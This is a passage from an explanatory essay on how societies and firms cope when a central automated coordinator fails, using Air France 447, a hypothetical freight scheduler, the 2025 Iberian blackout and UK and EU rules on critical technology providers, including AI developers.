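The captain returned at about 2:11:42, when the aircraft was already falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning stopped at about that time because the speed readings had become invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to bring the alarm back. The recordings end at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

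The pilots noticed the handover at once but never worked out what the aircraft was doing. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* relays the BEA's finding that the crew had completely lost their understanding of the situation after about a minute. The situation was harder to understand because the aircraft didn't directly display the angle at which its wings met the air. The pilots and the autopilot also depended on the same probes, so the cause of the handover deprived the pilots of information they needed. A freight dispatcher would be in a similar position if a corrupted port feed stopped the scheduler and she had no other way to know which berths were open.

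The captain had almost 11,000 flying hours, and the least experienced pilot had about 2,900. All three had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. But according to FlightGlobal, the BEA found that they did not apply that drill, that the shock of the disconnection explained the pilot's excessive movements, and that a lack of training in high-altitude handling made matters worse. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reports that the agency found no convincing evidence in the training records that the crew had developed and maintained the necessary skills.

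This accident shows that hours on duty are a poor measure of readiness, although one case can't show how often crews fail at such handovers. The co-pilot in the left seat had flown the outward leg to meet a rule on recent experience, but supervising an autopilot gives little practice in flying by hand at 35,000 feet.

### When people can do 8% of the work

Dispatchers have more time than pilots but far more decisions to make. Suppose that when the freight scheduler stops, 40 dispatchers take over and each needs three minutes per booking. Together they make 800 assignments an hour, or 8% of the normal 10,000, which leaves another 9,200 bookings unassigned every hour. During the UK's air traffic control failure in 2023, staff could enter about the same share of normal traffic by hand.

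| Hours since the failure | Bookings received | Assigned by hand | Waiting | Wait for a new booking, if served in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 800 | 9,200 | 11.5 hours |
| 6 | 60,000 | 4,800 | 55,200 | 2.9 days |
| 12 | 120,000 | 9,600 | 110,400 | 5.8 days |
| 24 | 240,000 | 19,200 | 220,800 | 11.5 days |

All these figures are calculated from invented inputs, and the last column assumes the scheduler stays down. If it returns after 24 hours and can handle 11,000 bookings an hour, it needs about nine more days to clear the backlog. In practice, some customers would give up and call truckers themselves, which would shorten the queue but leave duplicate bookings that someone would have to find.

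Serving customers in order would delay urgent cargo dangerously. A hospital that books insulin two hours after the failure would wait 23 hours for an assignment, behind thousands of less urgent loads such as gravel. If urgent cargo makes up 5% of bookings, or 500 an hour, the 40 dispatchers can assign all of it immediately and still assign 300 other loads an hour. This keeps every hospital supplied with the same staff and the same total number of assignments.

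The firm has to set this order of priority before the failure. If dispatchers spent only ten seconds judging the urgency of each new booking, sorting would occupy 28 of the 40 dispatchers. Each booking should therefore carry a priority code from the start, so that a simple program can sort the list. The firm also has to limit in advance how many bookings get the top code, because no customer would agree to a lower code during a crisis. If customers could choose the code freely and marked 20% of their cargo as urgent, 2,000 urgent bookings would arrive each hour and the urgent queue would grow by 1,200 an hour.

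### Keeping the fallback alive

A minimum service is a written promise of what the firm will still do without the system. For the scheduler, it might cover up to 800 bookings an hour of medicines, fresh food and fuel for three days. Writing it takes a few weeks of meetings and may upset some customers, who learn that their cargo will wait. But the firm can then work out how many people, phones and forms it needs, and customers with low priority know to keep more stock. Dispatchers can also handle more shipments by making decisions for whole groups, for example by sending all fish from one cold store on the same daily truck.

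They then need records they can read without the scheduler. Many hospitals keep paper forms and a separate copy of patients' medication lists for when computers are down. A depot could save its current assignments to a local computer every 15 minutes and print the urgent ones. This costs little, but when the scheduler failed, the copies would be missing up to 2,500 of the newest assignments across the system, and drivers would have to fill the gaps by phone. Bainbridge endorsed a similar precaution for factories, where direct wires can carry the most important readings to the operator without the computer.

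To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If each of the 40 dispatchers on duty did this for half an hour in every eight, they would handle about 50 bookings an hour by hand. At the earlier wage of $40 an hour, the time would cost about $880,000 a year. Where manual work is too risky, operators can practice on a simulator. Bainbridge noted that a primitive simulator is enough to teach a process's basic behavior, but that only a realistic and therefore expensive one can teach fast reactions. Nobody can simulate unforeseen faults, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault. *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2012) reports that the BEA likewise recommended initial and recurrent training for pilots in handling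 an aircraft near its limits and in working together in unexpected situations.

To test whether a whole team can take over, the firm has to switch the system off, because practice one booking at a time doesn't test this. Switching off the entire scheduler for an hour would leave 9,200 bookings waiting, and clearing them would take more than nine hours. If the firm has divided its customers into ten compartments, it can switch off one of them instead. The 40 dispatchers would then face 1,000 bookings and fall behind by 200, which that compartment's scheduler could clear in two hours. The exercise should sometimes start without warning, because dispatchers who know the date will study the position of every truck beforehand. The scheduler can keep running in the background, ready to take over again if someone makes a dangerous mistake.

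Van de Sande and colleagues recommend much the same for hospitals, with scheduled periods of work or simulation without AI. They also want hospitals to track doctors' performance with and without AI separately. This tracking is important because regular manual work may not be enough to preserve a skill, and a firm will know whether it is only by measuring performance without AI. The Polish doctors regularly worked without AI, and their detection rate still fell.

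### Where people can no longer take over

The largest cost is usually the people. Keeping 40 trained dispatchers on duty around the clock costs about $14 million a year, or 16 cents for each of the scheduler's 87.6 million annual assignments. For people to be able to take over completely from the scheduler, the firm would need 500 on duty, at $175 million a year, or $2 per assignment. Doing all the work by hand would cost the same, so automating would have saved the firm nothing on wages. The firm can reduce the cost by giving trained dispatchers other jobs, such as customer service, and calling them back in an emergency, provided they still practise.

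Growth makes the problem worse. If the scheduler's volume rises tenfold and the firm keeps the same 40 dispatchers, they can handle only 0.8% of bookings, and 5% are urgent. The firm would need 250 dispatchers on duty just to assign the urgent cargo. It can't count on hiring them during a failure, because the scheduler's 200 customers would be looking for the same people and calling the same truckers.

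Some failures happen too fast for people to step in, however many are hired. Bainbridge wrote that a failure that develops within seconds and without warning requires a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, nobody should build the process.

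## What central coordination gains, and who pays for resilience

Keeping enough dispatchers to replace the freight scheduler would cost as much as the scheduler saves on wages. But a shared coordinator also lets firms hold less stock and keep fewer spare trucks, though the extra stock and trucks would have helped them through a stoppage.

### What pooling saves

Suppose 16 regions each keep 100 units of safety stock, the extra stock that covers unusually high demand, for a total of 1,600 units. A coordinator that can send stock to whichever region needs it needs less in total, because demand is rarely high in every region at once. If demand in n regions is independent and equally variable, the standard deviation of total demand is √n times that of one region, so the safety stock needed is also √n times as large. The coordinator therefore needs 100 × √16, or 400 units, for the same protection.

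Pooling saves less if demand tends to rise in all regions at once. If the correlation in demand between regions is ρ, the pool needs 100 × √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)) units. For 16 regions, that is 800 units at ρ = 0.2, and at ρ = 1 pooling saves nothing.

The 1,200 units saved would also have carried the regions through a stoppage of the coordinator. If each region uses 50 units a day, 100 units last two days, while an even share of the pooled stock, 25 units, lasts half a day. The pooled stock also protects the regions only while someone moves it between them. Suppose 100 units cover demand up to two standard deviations above average, so that a region runs short in about 2% of delivery periods. With 25 units and no transfers, it would run short in about 31% of them. Typically, five of the 16 regions would be short even though the country as a whole had enough stock.

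Firms don't have to choose between one pool and 16.

| Separate pools | Regions in each | Total safety stock | Share of the possible saving | Regions hit if one coordinator stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1,600 | 0% | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 800 | 67% | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 566 | 86% | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 400 | 100% | 16 |

Four pools achieve two-thirds of the saving, and if one coordinator stops, it affects only a quarter of the regions, provided the four don't share a cause of failure. Firms can also treat goods differently, by pooling the gravel and keeping a two-day supply of insulin in every region.

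### The old dispute over central planning

Economists argued about how much one planner could coordinate long before computers could attempt it. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that socialist planners could not tell which uses of steel or labour were worthwhile, because without markets for materials and machines they would have no prices to compare. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error, raising them for goods in shortage and lowering them for goods in surplus. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that a computer could solve the equations for these prices in less than a second, and that the market looked like an outdated calculating device by comparison. He still accepted that some economic problems were too complex for any computer.

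In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that planners' lack of data is a bigger difficulty than calculation, because much of the data consists of what particular people know about their own time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail empty or half full. Prices let people act on such knowledge without sharing it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users use less of it without needing to know why.

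Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), argue that AI weakens both obstacles. It can turn know-how that people used to keep in their heads into data and process much more data in one place, so more decisions may move to the centre. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela had already rejected that kind of argument in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023). They hold that people discover the relevant knowledge by trading and competing, so without a market much of it would not exist for a computer to collect.

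Brynjolfsson and Hitzig seem closer to the truth about everyday freight. Trucks transmit their positions, and a scheduler with data on every booking should fill half-empty ships better than any one shipper could. The scheduler also works inside a market, where customers can compare its prices with a rival's. But it won't have information about a strike that dockers have discussed only among themselves, and customers who want priority have a reason to exaggerate how urgent their cargo is.

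The dispute was mostly about whether a planner would decide well, and it left open what happens if the planner stops working. If one of Hayek's shippers falls ill, others can fill the ships. But if a scheduler has put all the shippers out of business and then fails, the market can't quickly take over again, because their knowledge of ships and customers has gone out of date.

### Why some failures don't average out

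*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) shows that trouble at one firm can affect the total output of an economy with millions of firms if enough of them depend on it as a supplier. Suppose 100 equal firms each have output that varies by 10%, independently of one another. Their total output varies by only 1%, and with 10,000 firms it would vary by 0.1%. Now suppose that every firm also buys from the same supplier and passes on half of that supplier's ups and downs. If the supplier's output varies by 10%, the total varies by about 5%, however many firms there are.

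Real economies lie between these cases. Acemoglu and colleagues used American data on which industries supply which to estimate that having n industries reduces volatility by a factor of at most about n^0.15, compared with n^0.5 if shocks averaged out fully. With 10,000 industries, volatility would fall by a factor of at most about four instead of 100.

The model assumes that shocks to different industries are independent and that each industry always spends the same share of its budget on each input. It is therefore better suited to ordinary fluctuations than to the sudden loss of a hub. It also makes a supplier's influence proportional to its sales, so the failure of a freight scheduler that charged very little would look almost harmless.

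Baqaee and Farhi, in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), explain why a sector's sales can be a poor guide to how much a shock to it would reduce total output. Sales are enough to estimate the loss from a small change in an efficient economy, by Hulten's theorem. If a sector's sales equal 1% of the economy's output and its productivity falls by 10%, total output falls by 0.1%. For large changes, the loss also depends on how easily other firms can replace what the sector supplies. If they can't, each further fall in its productivity reduces total output by more than the last.

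Suppose freight scheduling accounts for 1% of spending and falls to a fraction x of its normal volume, while the supply of everything else stays fixed. In a standard model, output falls to

[0.99 + 0.01 × x^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

of its normal level. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily users can replace one input with another, and a low σ means they can hardly do so. The values in the table are invented, except that 8% is the share of bookings the 40 dispatchers in the freight example could make by hand.

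| Scheduling still available | Loss of output if only size mattered | Loss if σ = 0.5 | Loss if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| 8% | 0.9% | 10% | 75% |

The methods give similar estimates for a small disruption and very different ones for a large one. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the nonlinear effects behind this difference tripled the impact of the 1970s oil shocks. The estimated loss depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure and usually rises with time as people find alternatives. In their full model, workers and materials can also move to the damaged sector, which reduces the loss. The table leaves out this movement, so it describes the first days of a stoppage better than the third month.

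A supply network can also collapse after a small change that affects every link. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, study firms that need several customised inputs, which they can't simply buy from a stranger when a supplier fails. Suppose each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. Each supply relationship works with probability x, but it helps only if the supplier itself can produce. The share r of firms that can produce then satisfies

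r = [1 − (1 − xr)²]²

If x is 95%, about 99% of firms can produce. The share falls to 97% when x is 90%, and to 86% when x is 85%. Below about 84.4%, the equation's only solution is zero, and production stops everywhere. Each failed firm disables some of its customers, which disable some of theirs, and two suppliers per input are no longer enough to contain the damage.

The cliff depends on very long supply chains. If x is 84% but the chain has only five stages, about 87% of firms at the last stage can still produce. Real supply chains are effectively longer because they contain loops, as when refineries need trucks and trucks need fuel. However, stocks of fuel and parts give people time to repair links before the damage travels around the loop.

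The model also assumes that, for a given x, relationships fail independently. A shared freight scheduler could lower x for every relationship on the same day, because all customised parts have to be shipped. Elliott and colleagues show that firms that choose their own spending on reliable relationships can end up at the edge of the cliff, whereas a planner who counted everyone's losses would stay away from it.

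### Who pays for a backup

The same problem appears with a single backup. Suppose a backup for the freight scheduler would cost a customer $100,000 a year and prevent 78 hours of outage, as the second copy did in the beta-factor example. Each hour of outage costs the customer $1,000 and its trading partners a total of $500 (both figures are invented). The backup would save the customer only $78,000 a year, so the customer doesn't buy it. But it would save the customer and its partners a combined $117,000, so as a group they are $17,000 a year worse off without it.

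The partners could solve this by contributing at least $22,000, since they would gain $39,000. Two partners could probably agree on that easily, but if there are 30, each gains only $1,300 and has a reason to let the other 29 pay. A contract can help by making the customer compensate its partners for downtime. A little over $282 an hour would make the backup worth buying. However, cloud contracts often limit compensation to a partial refund of the fee, which may be a tiny fraction of what an outage costs.

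Refusing to pay for a backup is sometimes the right decision. If the partners lost only $250 an hour, the total saving would be $97,500, less than the backup would cost. At the original figures, a third copy would prevent only 42 more minutes of downtime and save about $1,050, so it would not be worth $100,000.

Both loss figures apply when one customer fails alone. If all 200 customers lose the scheduler together, their partners can't turn to someone else, so the harm per hour is likely to be greater. The backup is then more valuable to society, provided it works. It might fail if all 200 customers chose the same backup provider and it lacked the capacity to serve them at once.

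Competition makes it harder for firms to pay for resilience voluntarily. A firm that dismissed its 40 standby dispatchers could charge 16 cents less per assignment. Customers would see the lower price every day, but it might be years before they noticed the difference in protection.

### The case for one strong provider

Buying from many providers is not always safer. A large provider can afford several data centres, regular backup tests and specialists who watch for attacks at night, but one with three engineers usually can't.

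Suppose 200 firms can either all use one strong provider that is down 0.1% of the time, or split themselves among ten weak ones that are each down 1% of the time, independently. The firms lose 1,752 firm-hours a year with the strong provider and 17,520 with the weak ones. The strong provider's outages stop all 200 firms at once, but if an hour of downtime costs a firm the same whether or not others are down, its outages cost the firms a tenth as much in total.

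The choice between one strong provider and several weak ones depends on how fast the harm grows with the number of firms that are down together. If doubling that number quadruples the harm, the strong provider is still about 8% better. If doubling it multiplies the harm by eight, the weak providers do only about an eighth as much damage as the strong one. One provider is therefore a good choice for services whose customers can wait or help one another, and a poor choice for a service that every hospital and food warehouse needs on the same day.

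Adding a provider also creates another system to secure. A firm with two schedulers can keep working when one fails, but a leak from either can expose its customer list. If each independently has a 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is almost 4%. A company that handles medical records may reasonably accept more downtime to avoid the added risk.

The argument is weakest in assuming only 0.1% downtime. ChatGPT and Claude were down four to six times as much in the summer of 2026, despite their large engineering teams, and CrowdStrike was a leading security company when it sent out its faulty update. A strong provider is also a more attractive target, and good engineering would not have stopped the government order that withdrew Fable 5.

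### The N−1 rule

Electricity grids combine central optimisation with a fixed minimum of resilience. Operators use the cheapest available power across a whole region, but they must keep the grid able to survive the loss of any one element, such as a power line or a generator. Engineers call this the N−1 rule, because a grid with N elements must still work with N − 1. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) defines the rule as requiring the remaining elements to handle the new situation without exceeding the grid's safety limits.

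Suppose a city uses 150 megawatts (MW) and two lines connect it to a distant power plant that charges $30 per megawatt-hour. Each line can carry 100 MW. The cheapest plan sends 75 MW down each, but if one failed, the other would have to carry all 150 MW, which is more than it can handle. Under the N−1 rule, the operator brings in only 100 MW and buys the other 50 from a local plant at $70. This costs the city an extra $2,000 an hour, even though the lines seldom fail.

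A fast response can reduce that cost. The regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allows operators to accept a temporary overload after a failure if they have prepared a remedy that works in time. If the surviving line can carry 150 MW for 15 minutes and the local plant can start in ten minutes, the city can use the cheap power until a line fails.

To apply the rule, operators keep a list of possible failures, simulate each one and change their plans if the result would be unsafe. The regulation treats the loss of one element as an ordinary case. Several losses with a common cause go on the list if conditions such as the weather make them much more likely, or if they would have a high impact. Simultaneous losses without a common cause are classed separately as "out-of-range". Operators also don't have to meet the rule while they are switching equipment or preparing a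 remedy.

A freight scheduler could follow a similar rule by planning so that losing any one port, warehouse or trucking company would not strand urgent cargo. But the ordinary cases on a grid operator's list are losses of physical equipment, not of the software that makes the plan. A freight scheduler's list would also have to include the loss of the scheduler itself and of the cloud and login service it needs.

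### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first of its kind. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that planners' checks beforehand had shown no violation of the N−1 rule, and Digital Substation, another trade publication, reports that the grid still met the rule that morning.

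Excessive voltage caused the 2025 Iberian blackout. Voltage is roughly the electrical equivalent of pressure in a water pipe. Power plants can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. They have to do this near where the voltage is high, because reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances. Only ten conventional plants were controlling voltage in Spain that day, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the solar and wind plants were (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that ten was the lowest number scheduled on any day in 2025.

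Power swung back and forth across the grid shortly after noon and again at 12:19. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, calmed the swings by reconnecting idle lines and cutting exports. These steps also left the lines more lightly loaded, which pushes voltage up.

How the operator cut exports made this worse. According to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the process treated the whole country as a single point and chose the cheapest offers to reduce output. Most came from solar plants in the south, far from the French border, so the cuts reduced the load on more lines. The solar plants also absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when they produced less, and the voltage rose further. The process had no way to take into account that the cheapest choice for the country was a bad one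 for the south.

At 12:32:57 a protection system disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW of generation. The plants behind it had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage at nearby plants. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists the next large losses as 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. The whole peninsula had lost power by 12:33:24.

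Automatic protection then disconnected customers, which is the right response when a grid has too little power. But those customers had also been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage again. Bialek reports that blocking the disconnections would not have prevented the blackout.

### What the rule did not test

Red Eléctrica (2025) concluded that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". Red Eléctrica has an interest in that conclusion, since Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, opened an investigation into the company in April 2026. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, describes the conditions as challenging but neither unforeseeable nor unmanageable.

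Both can be right. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) distinguishes the exact sequence of events, which would have been hard to predict, from the underlying weaknesses, which were visible in advance. The standard N−1 check calculates where the grid settles after one loss, but not how each loss raises the voltage at the next plant within seconds. It also checks voltages on the main network, while many plants disconnected because of voltages inside their own local networks. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the main network was at about 418 kilovolts, well under the Spanish limit of 435.

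The plan also relied on plants following the rules, which Red Eléctrica acknowledges it always assumed in its daily calculations. But several conventional plants responded as required less than 75% of the time, and ENTSO-E's panel found that they faced no economic consequence for it. Like the firm that declined the $100,000 backup, a plant that controlled voltage poorly saved itself trouble while others bore the risk. A freight firm that pays a second provider for reserved capacity has the same problem as Red Eléctrica if it never checks that the capacity is there.

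Some of the protection was too slow. Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. In France, Bialek writes, about half can connect automatically. Red Eléctrica had also asked another power plant to start, but that plant needed an hour and a half to do so.

More central calculation might have helped. Albustami and Taha developed a method to test whether one event would set off a chain of disconnections. In simulations of 185 events on four test grids, it flagged all 55 dangerous ones with only five false alarms, though nobody has yet compared it with measurements from a real grid. Local control also worked well in their simulations. When each plant adjusted its reactive power to its own voltage measurements, the worst events on three of the grids disconnected 2, 0 and 1 plants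 instead of 11, 4 and 17.

Portugal already used its larger renewable plants this way and had no voltage trouble until the collapse of Spain's grid brought down its own. Spanish plants could have done the same. UKERC notes that Red Eléctrica had identified the gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a rule change. Plants used this way need no central instructions in an emergency, so they can keep supporting the grid when the central plan is wrong or arrives too late. A freight depot could likewise follow a standing rule to stop accepting gravel when its yard is nearly full, whatever the scheduler proposes.

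The lines to France disconnected automatically at 12:33:21, which kept the disturbance from spreading to the rest of Europe, and operators later used them to help restart the Spanish grid. Portugal had its power back after about 12 hours and Spain after about 16, which Bialek considers relatively quick. But the CNMC has since warned that Spain had never fully tested its process for restoring power (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). Before the blackout, nobody could have known whether restoring power would take 16 hours or several days.

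## What regulators can require, and where their powers end

Spain's competition regulator could investigate the grid operator because electricity is a regulated industry. Most AI services have no comparable supervisor. The main exceptions are in finance, where the UK and the EU now directly oversee some of the technology companies that banks, insurers and exchanges depend on.

### The UK's critical third parties

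British regulators could always question a bank about its cloud provider, but they had little power over the provider until Parliament changed the law in 2023. According to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties. It usually acts on advice from the Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority, but it may act without their advice.

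Before designating a supplier, the Treasury must judge whether failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how essential the services are and how many firms use them. The test therefore concerns the harm a failure would do, regardless of how likely the failure is. In a letter quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the Treasury wrote that designation implies no judgement on a service's quality, security or reliability.

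The three regulators' rules apply as soon as the Treasury designates a provider. Within a year, the provider must map the people, systems and suppliers that each critical service needs. Every year it must test whether it could keep those services running through a severe but plausible disruption. It must report serious incidents to the regulators and affected customers, sending a first notice, updates and a final account of the cause. It must assess its own compliance within three months of designation and then every year.

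These duties depend heavily on the provider's honesty and its ability to imagine what could go wrong. The company that controls aircraft over the UK would probably not have thought to test a flight plan with two waypoints called DVL. The regulators can demand information and call for a report by an outside expert. This gives them some protection against a provider's flattering assessment of itself, but not against a scenario nobody has considered.

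Incident reports can also miss failures that do only a little harm to each firm. If a fault in the freight scheduler misrouted only a few extra containers a day for each customer, no customer would think it worth reporting to a regulator. An authority could detect a silent failure like this only by collecting records of small errors from many firms and adding them up.

### Four cloud companies and no AI developer

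The Treasury announced its first designations on 10 July 2026, and oversight began three days later. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury described them as the largest cloud providers to the UK financial sector. News reports up to late November 2026 mention no further designations.

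The Treasury did not designate any company as a developer of AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to models through their clouds, so regulators may examine some AI services along with the cloud. But a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic depends on a company outside the regime. Several of ChatGPT's outages in 2026 began in OpenAI's own login, routing and database systems, which a cloud provider's resilience tests would not cover.

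In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee had recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI providers as well as the major cloud providers. The Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first decisions by the end of the year. When it named the four cloud companies, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the decision but said there might come a time to consider "designating specific AI firms". According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the committee wants close monitoring so that the failure of a major provider doesn't leave the UK vulnerable. The Treasury expects to designate more providers but intends to keep the total small.

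Waiting is defensible while banks can still operate without any particular model. The Treasury will also have better evidence soon, because from 18 March 2027 financial firms must follow new rules on reporting incidents and suppliers. But the regime existed for 18 months before the Treasury designated anyone, and a review commissioned by the FCA expects much of the critical infrastructure of financial services to run on AI by 2030. If the Treasury waits until banks can't operate without a particular model, its developer may not have had to pass any resilience tests while banks were coming to depend on the model.

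### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It gives financial firms more detailed duties than the UK's regime for suppliers does, and puts the most important suppliers under direct oversight.

Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for IT services and mark those that support critical functions. For each marked contract, it must have a tested plan for leaving the supplier without interrupting its own business. It must also test the systems behind its critical functions every year. Supervisors require some larger firms to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least once every three years. As Playtech's *Băncile pot fi date peste cap și fără hackeri* points out, a bank's managers remain responsible for knowing what would happen if a supplier failed, regardless of the contract's terms.

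The registers also help the authorities choose which suppliers to oversee, because thousands of registers together show which companies many banks share. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities published their first list of 19 critical providers in November 2025. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, SAP, Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom and Orange. Some of these companies build AI models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral were not on the list. The authorities have to update the list every year, so they can add an AI developer without waiting for a new law.

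An EU overseer can inspect a critical provider, recommend changes, and impose daily penalties if the provider refuses to supply information or allow an inspection. If the provider rejects a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat works well against a supplier that banks could easily replace, but ordering a bank to stop using the only cloud its payments run on would cause the outage the authorities wanted to prevent.

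Rules have not yet made most banks' systems sound. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) found cyber and information technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders in its latest supervisory review and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores. The 92% figure probably covers both minor and dangerous faults, and supervisors find more faults when they look harder. Still, a bank with weak basic systems is unlikely to carry out a difficult exit plan smoothly.

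### What the European Central Bank knows about shared AI suppliers

The ECB paper *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), published on 18 November 2026, draws on surveys, earlier research and evidence from banks and investment funds. Its central warning, as reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), is that financial firms can share a risk even if they use AI for different tasks. For example, if one bank's fraud detector and another's credit-scoring tool use the same model, both may stop when it does.

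The paper's adoption figures are too broad to show how many banks have given AI a job they couldn't quickly take back. About 20% of EU businesses used at least one AI technology in 2025, roughly 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024, but that includes businesses that only use AI to translate an occasional email. In Anthropic's data on its Claude.ai service, the share of task-oriented conversations in which people handed over the work rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, but that data covers only one company's customers.

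The researchers also estimated how AI might affect about 4.5 million companies worldwide. They used a large language model to assess a sample of 100,000, then trained another model on the results and applied it to descriptions of the rest. According to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztet az EKB* (2026), 20% of companies had above-average potential benefits and below-average risks, 19% were above average on both, and 60% were below average on both. Fewer than 0.5% had high risks without high benefits.

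These estimates matter to banks because a borrower that loses customers to AI-using rivals may stop repaying its loans. They measure exposure to competition but not dependence on a shared supplier. A gravel company whose trucks all depend on one AI scheduler could be rated low-risk because AI can't replace gravel. Another weakness is that the second model was trained on the first one's judgements, so it could repeat the same mistake across millions of companies.

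A companion paper, Wendelborn (2026), in *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, has better evidence on suppliers. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that about a fifth of cyber incidents at euro zone banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside providers. Malicious actions accounted for a relatively small share of major incidents, so a regulator that considered only hackers would miss many of the failures that banks have.

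The ECB also sees an advantage in large suppliers, which often have privileged access to the most capable AI models and to people who know how to use them for defence. But it is concerned that banks can't easily replace these suppliers and that most are based outside the EU. It also suggests that authorities advise bank customers to keep enough cash for a disruption. Cash lets shoppers pay without a computer, but a supermarket still needs a till that opens and staff who can count change.

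The paper on AI adoption calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. The data should come first, because existing laws already let authorities add AI developers to their lists of critical providers, but authorities need the data to know which ones to add. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić likewise warns of heavy reliance on a small cluster of providers in his foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). He also says that AI-related firms are taking on more debt, and that circular financing, in which they fund one another's purchases, makes real demand hard to judge. A supplier can therefore run out of money and disappear even if all its data centres work.

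### The Financial Stability Board's warning

In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about several threats to the financial system. He called the effect of advanced AI on cyber risk the most immediate (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*).

In *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, Martin (2026) reports that Bailey asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". This is much harder than the usual test, which tests one firm at a time. Suppose the freight scheduler's 200 customers each make 50 bookings an hour and plan to use the same backup provider, which has room for 1,500 more bookings an hour. All 200 would pass if they tested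 the switch on different days, but if the scheduler failed for everyone, the backup could serve only 30 of them. No customer could discover this by testing alone, so someone with authority over many firms has to organise a joint test.

InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026) reports that Bailey also raised a concern in the letter that differences between countries' laws, security and ability to recover could make an incident worse. He told the ministers that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*.

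At the Financial Stability Board, Bailey could only make requests. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the Board as an advisory body, and the Board's guidance on human oversight of AI agents is also voluntary. As governor of the Bank of England, Bailey has legal powers over the four designated cloud companies, but only for their services to British finance.

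### Six instruments and the failures they address

Regulators could go further than either regime. The six instruments below address different failures, so a government that chose one because it was cheap or popular could fail to address the most likely failure.

| Instrument | What it helps with most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency map | Finding a shared supplier before it fails | Different models that make the same errors |
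| Required fallback test | Outages and sudden withdrawals | A rush to one backup, unless firms test together |
| Portability rule | Withdrawals that last weeks or longer | Outages that last hours |
| Limit on concentration | One supplier stopping a whole industry | Faults the permitted suppliers share |
| Public computing capacity | Commercial providers that are down, full or withdrawn | Missing data, permissions and staff |
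| Insurance | Bankruptcy after a failure | The interrupted service itself |

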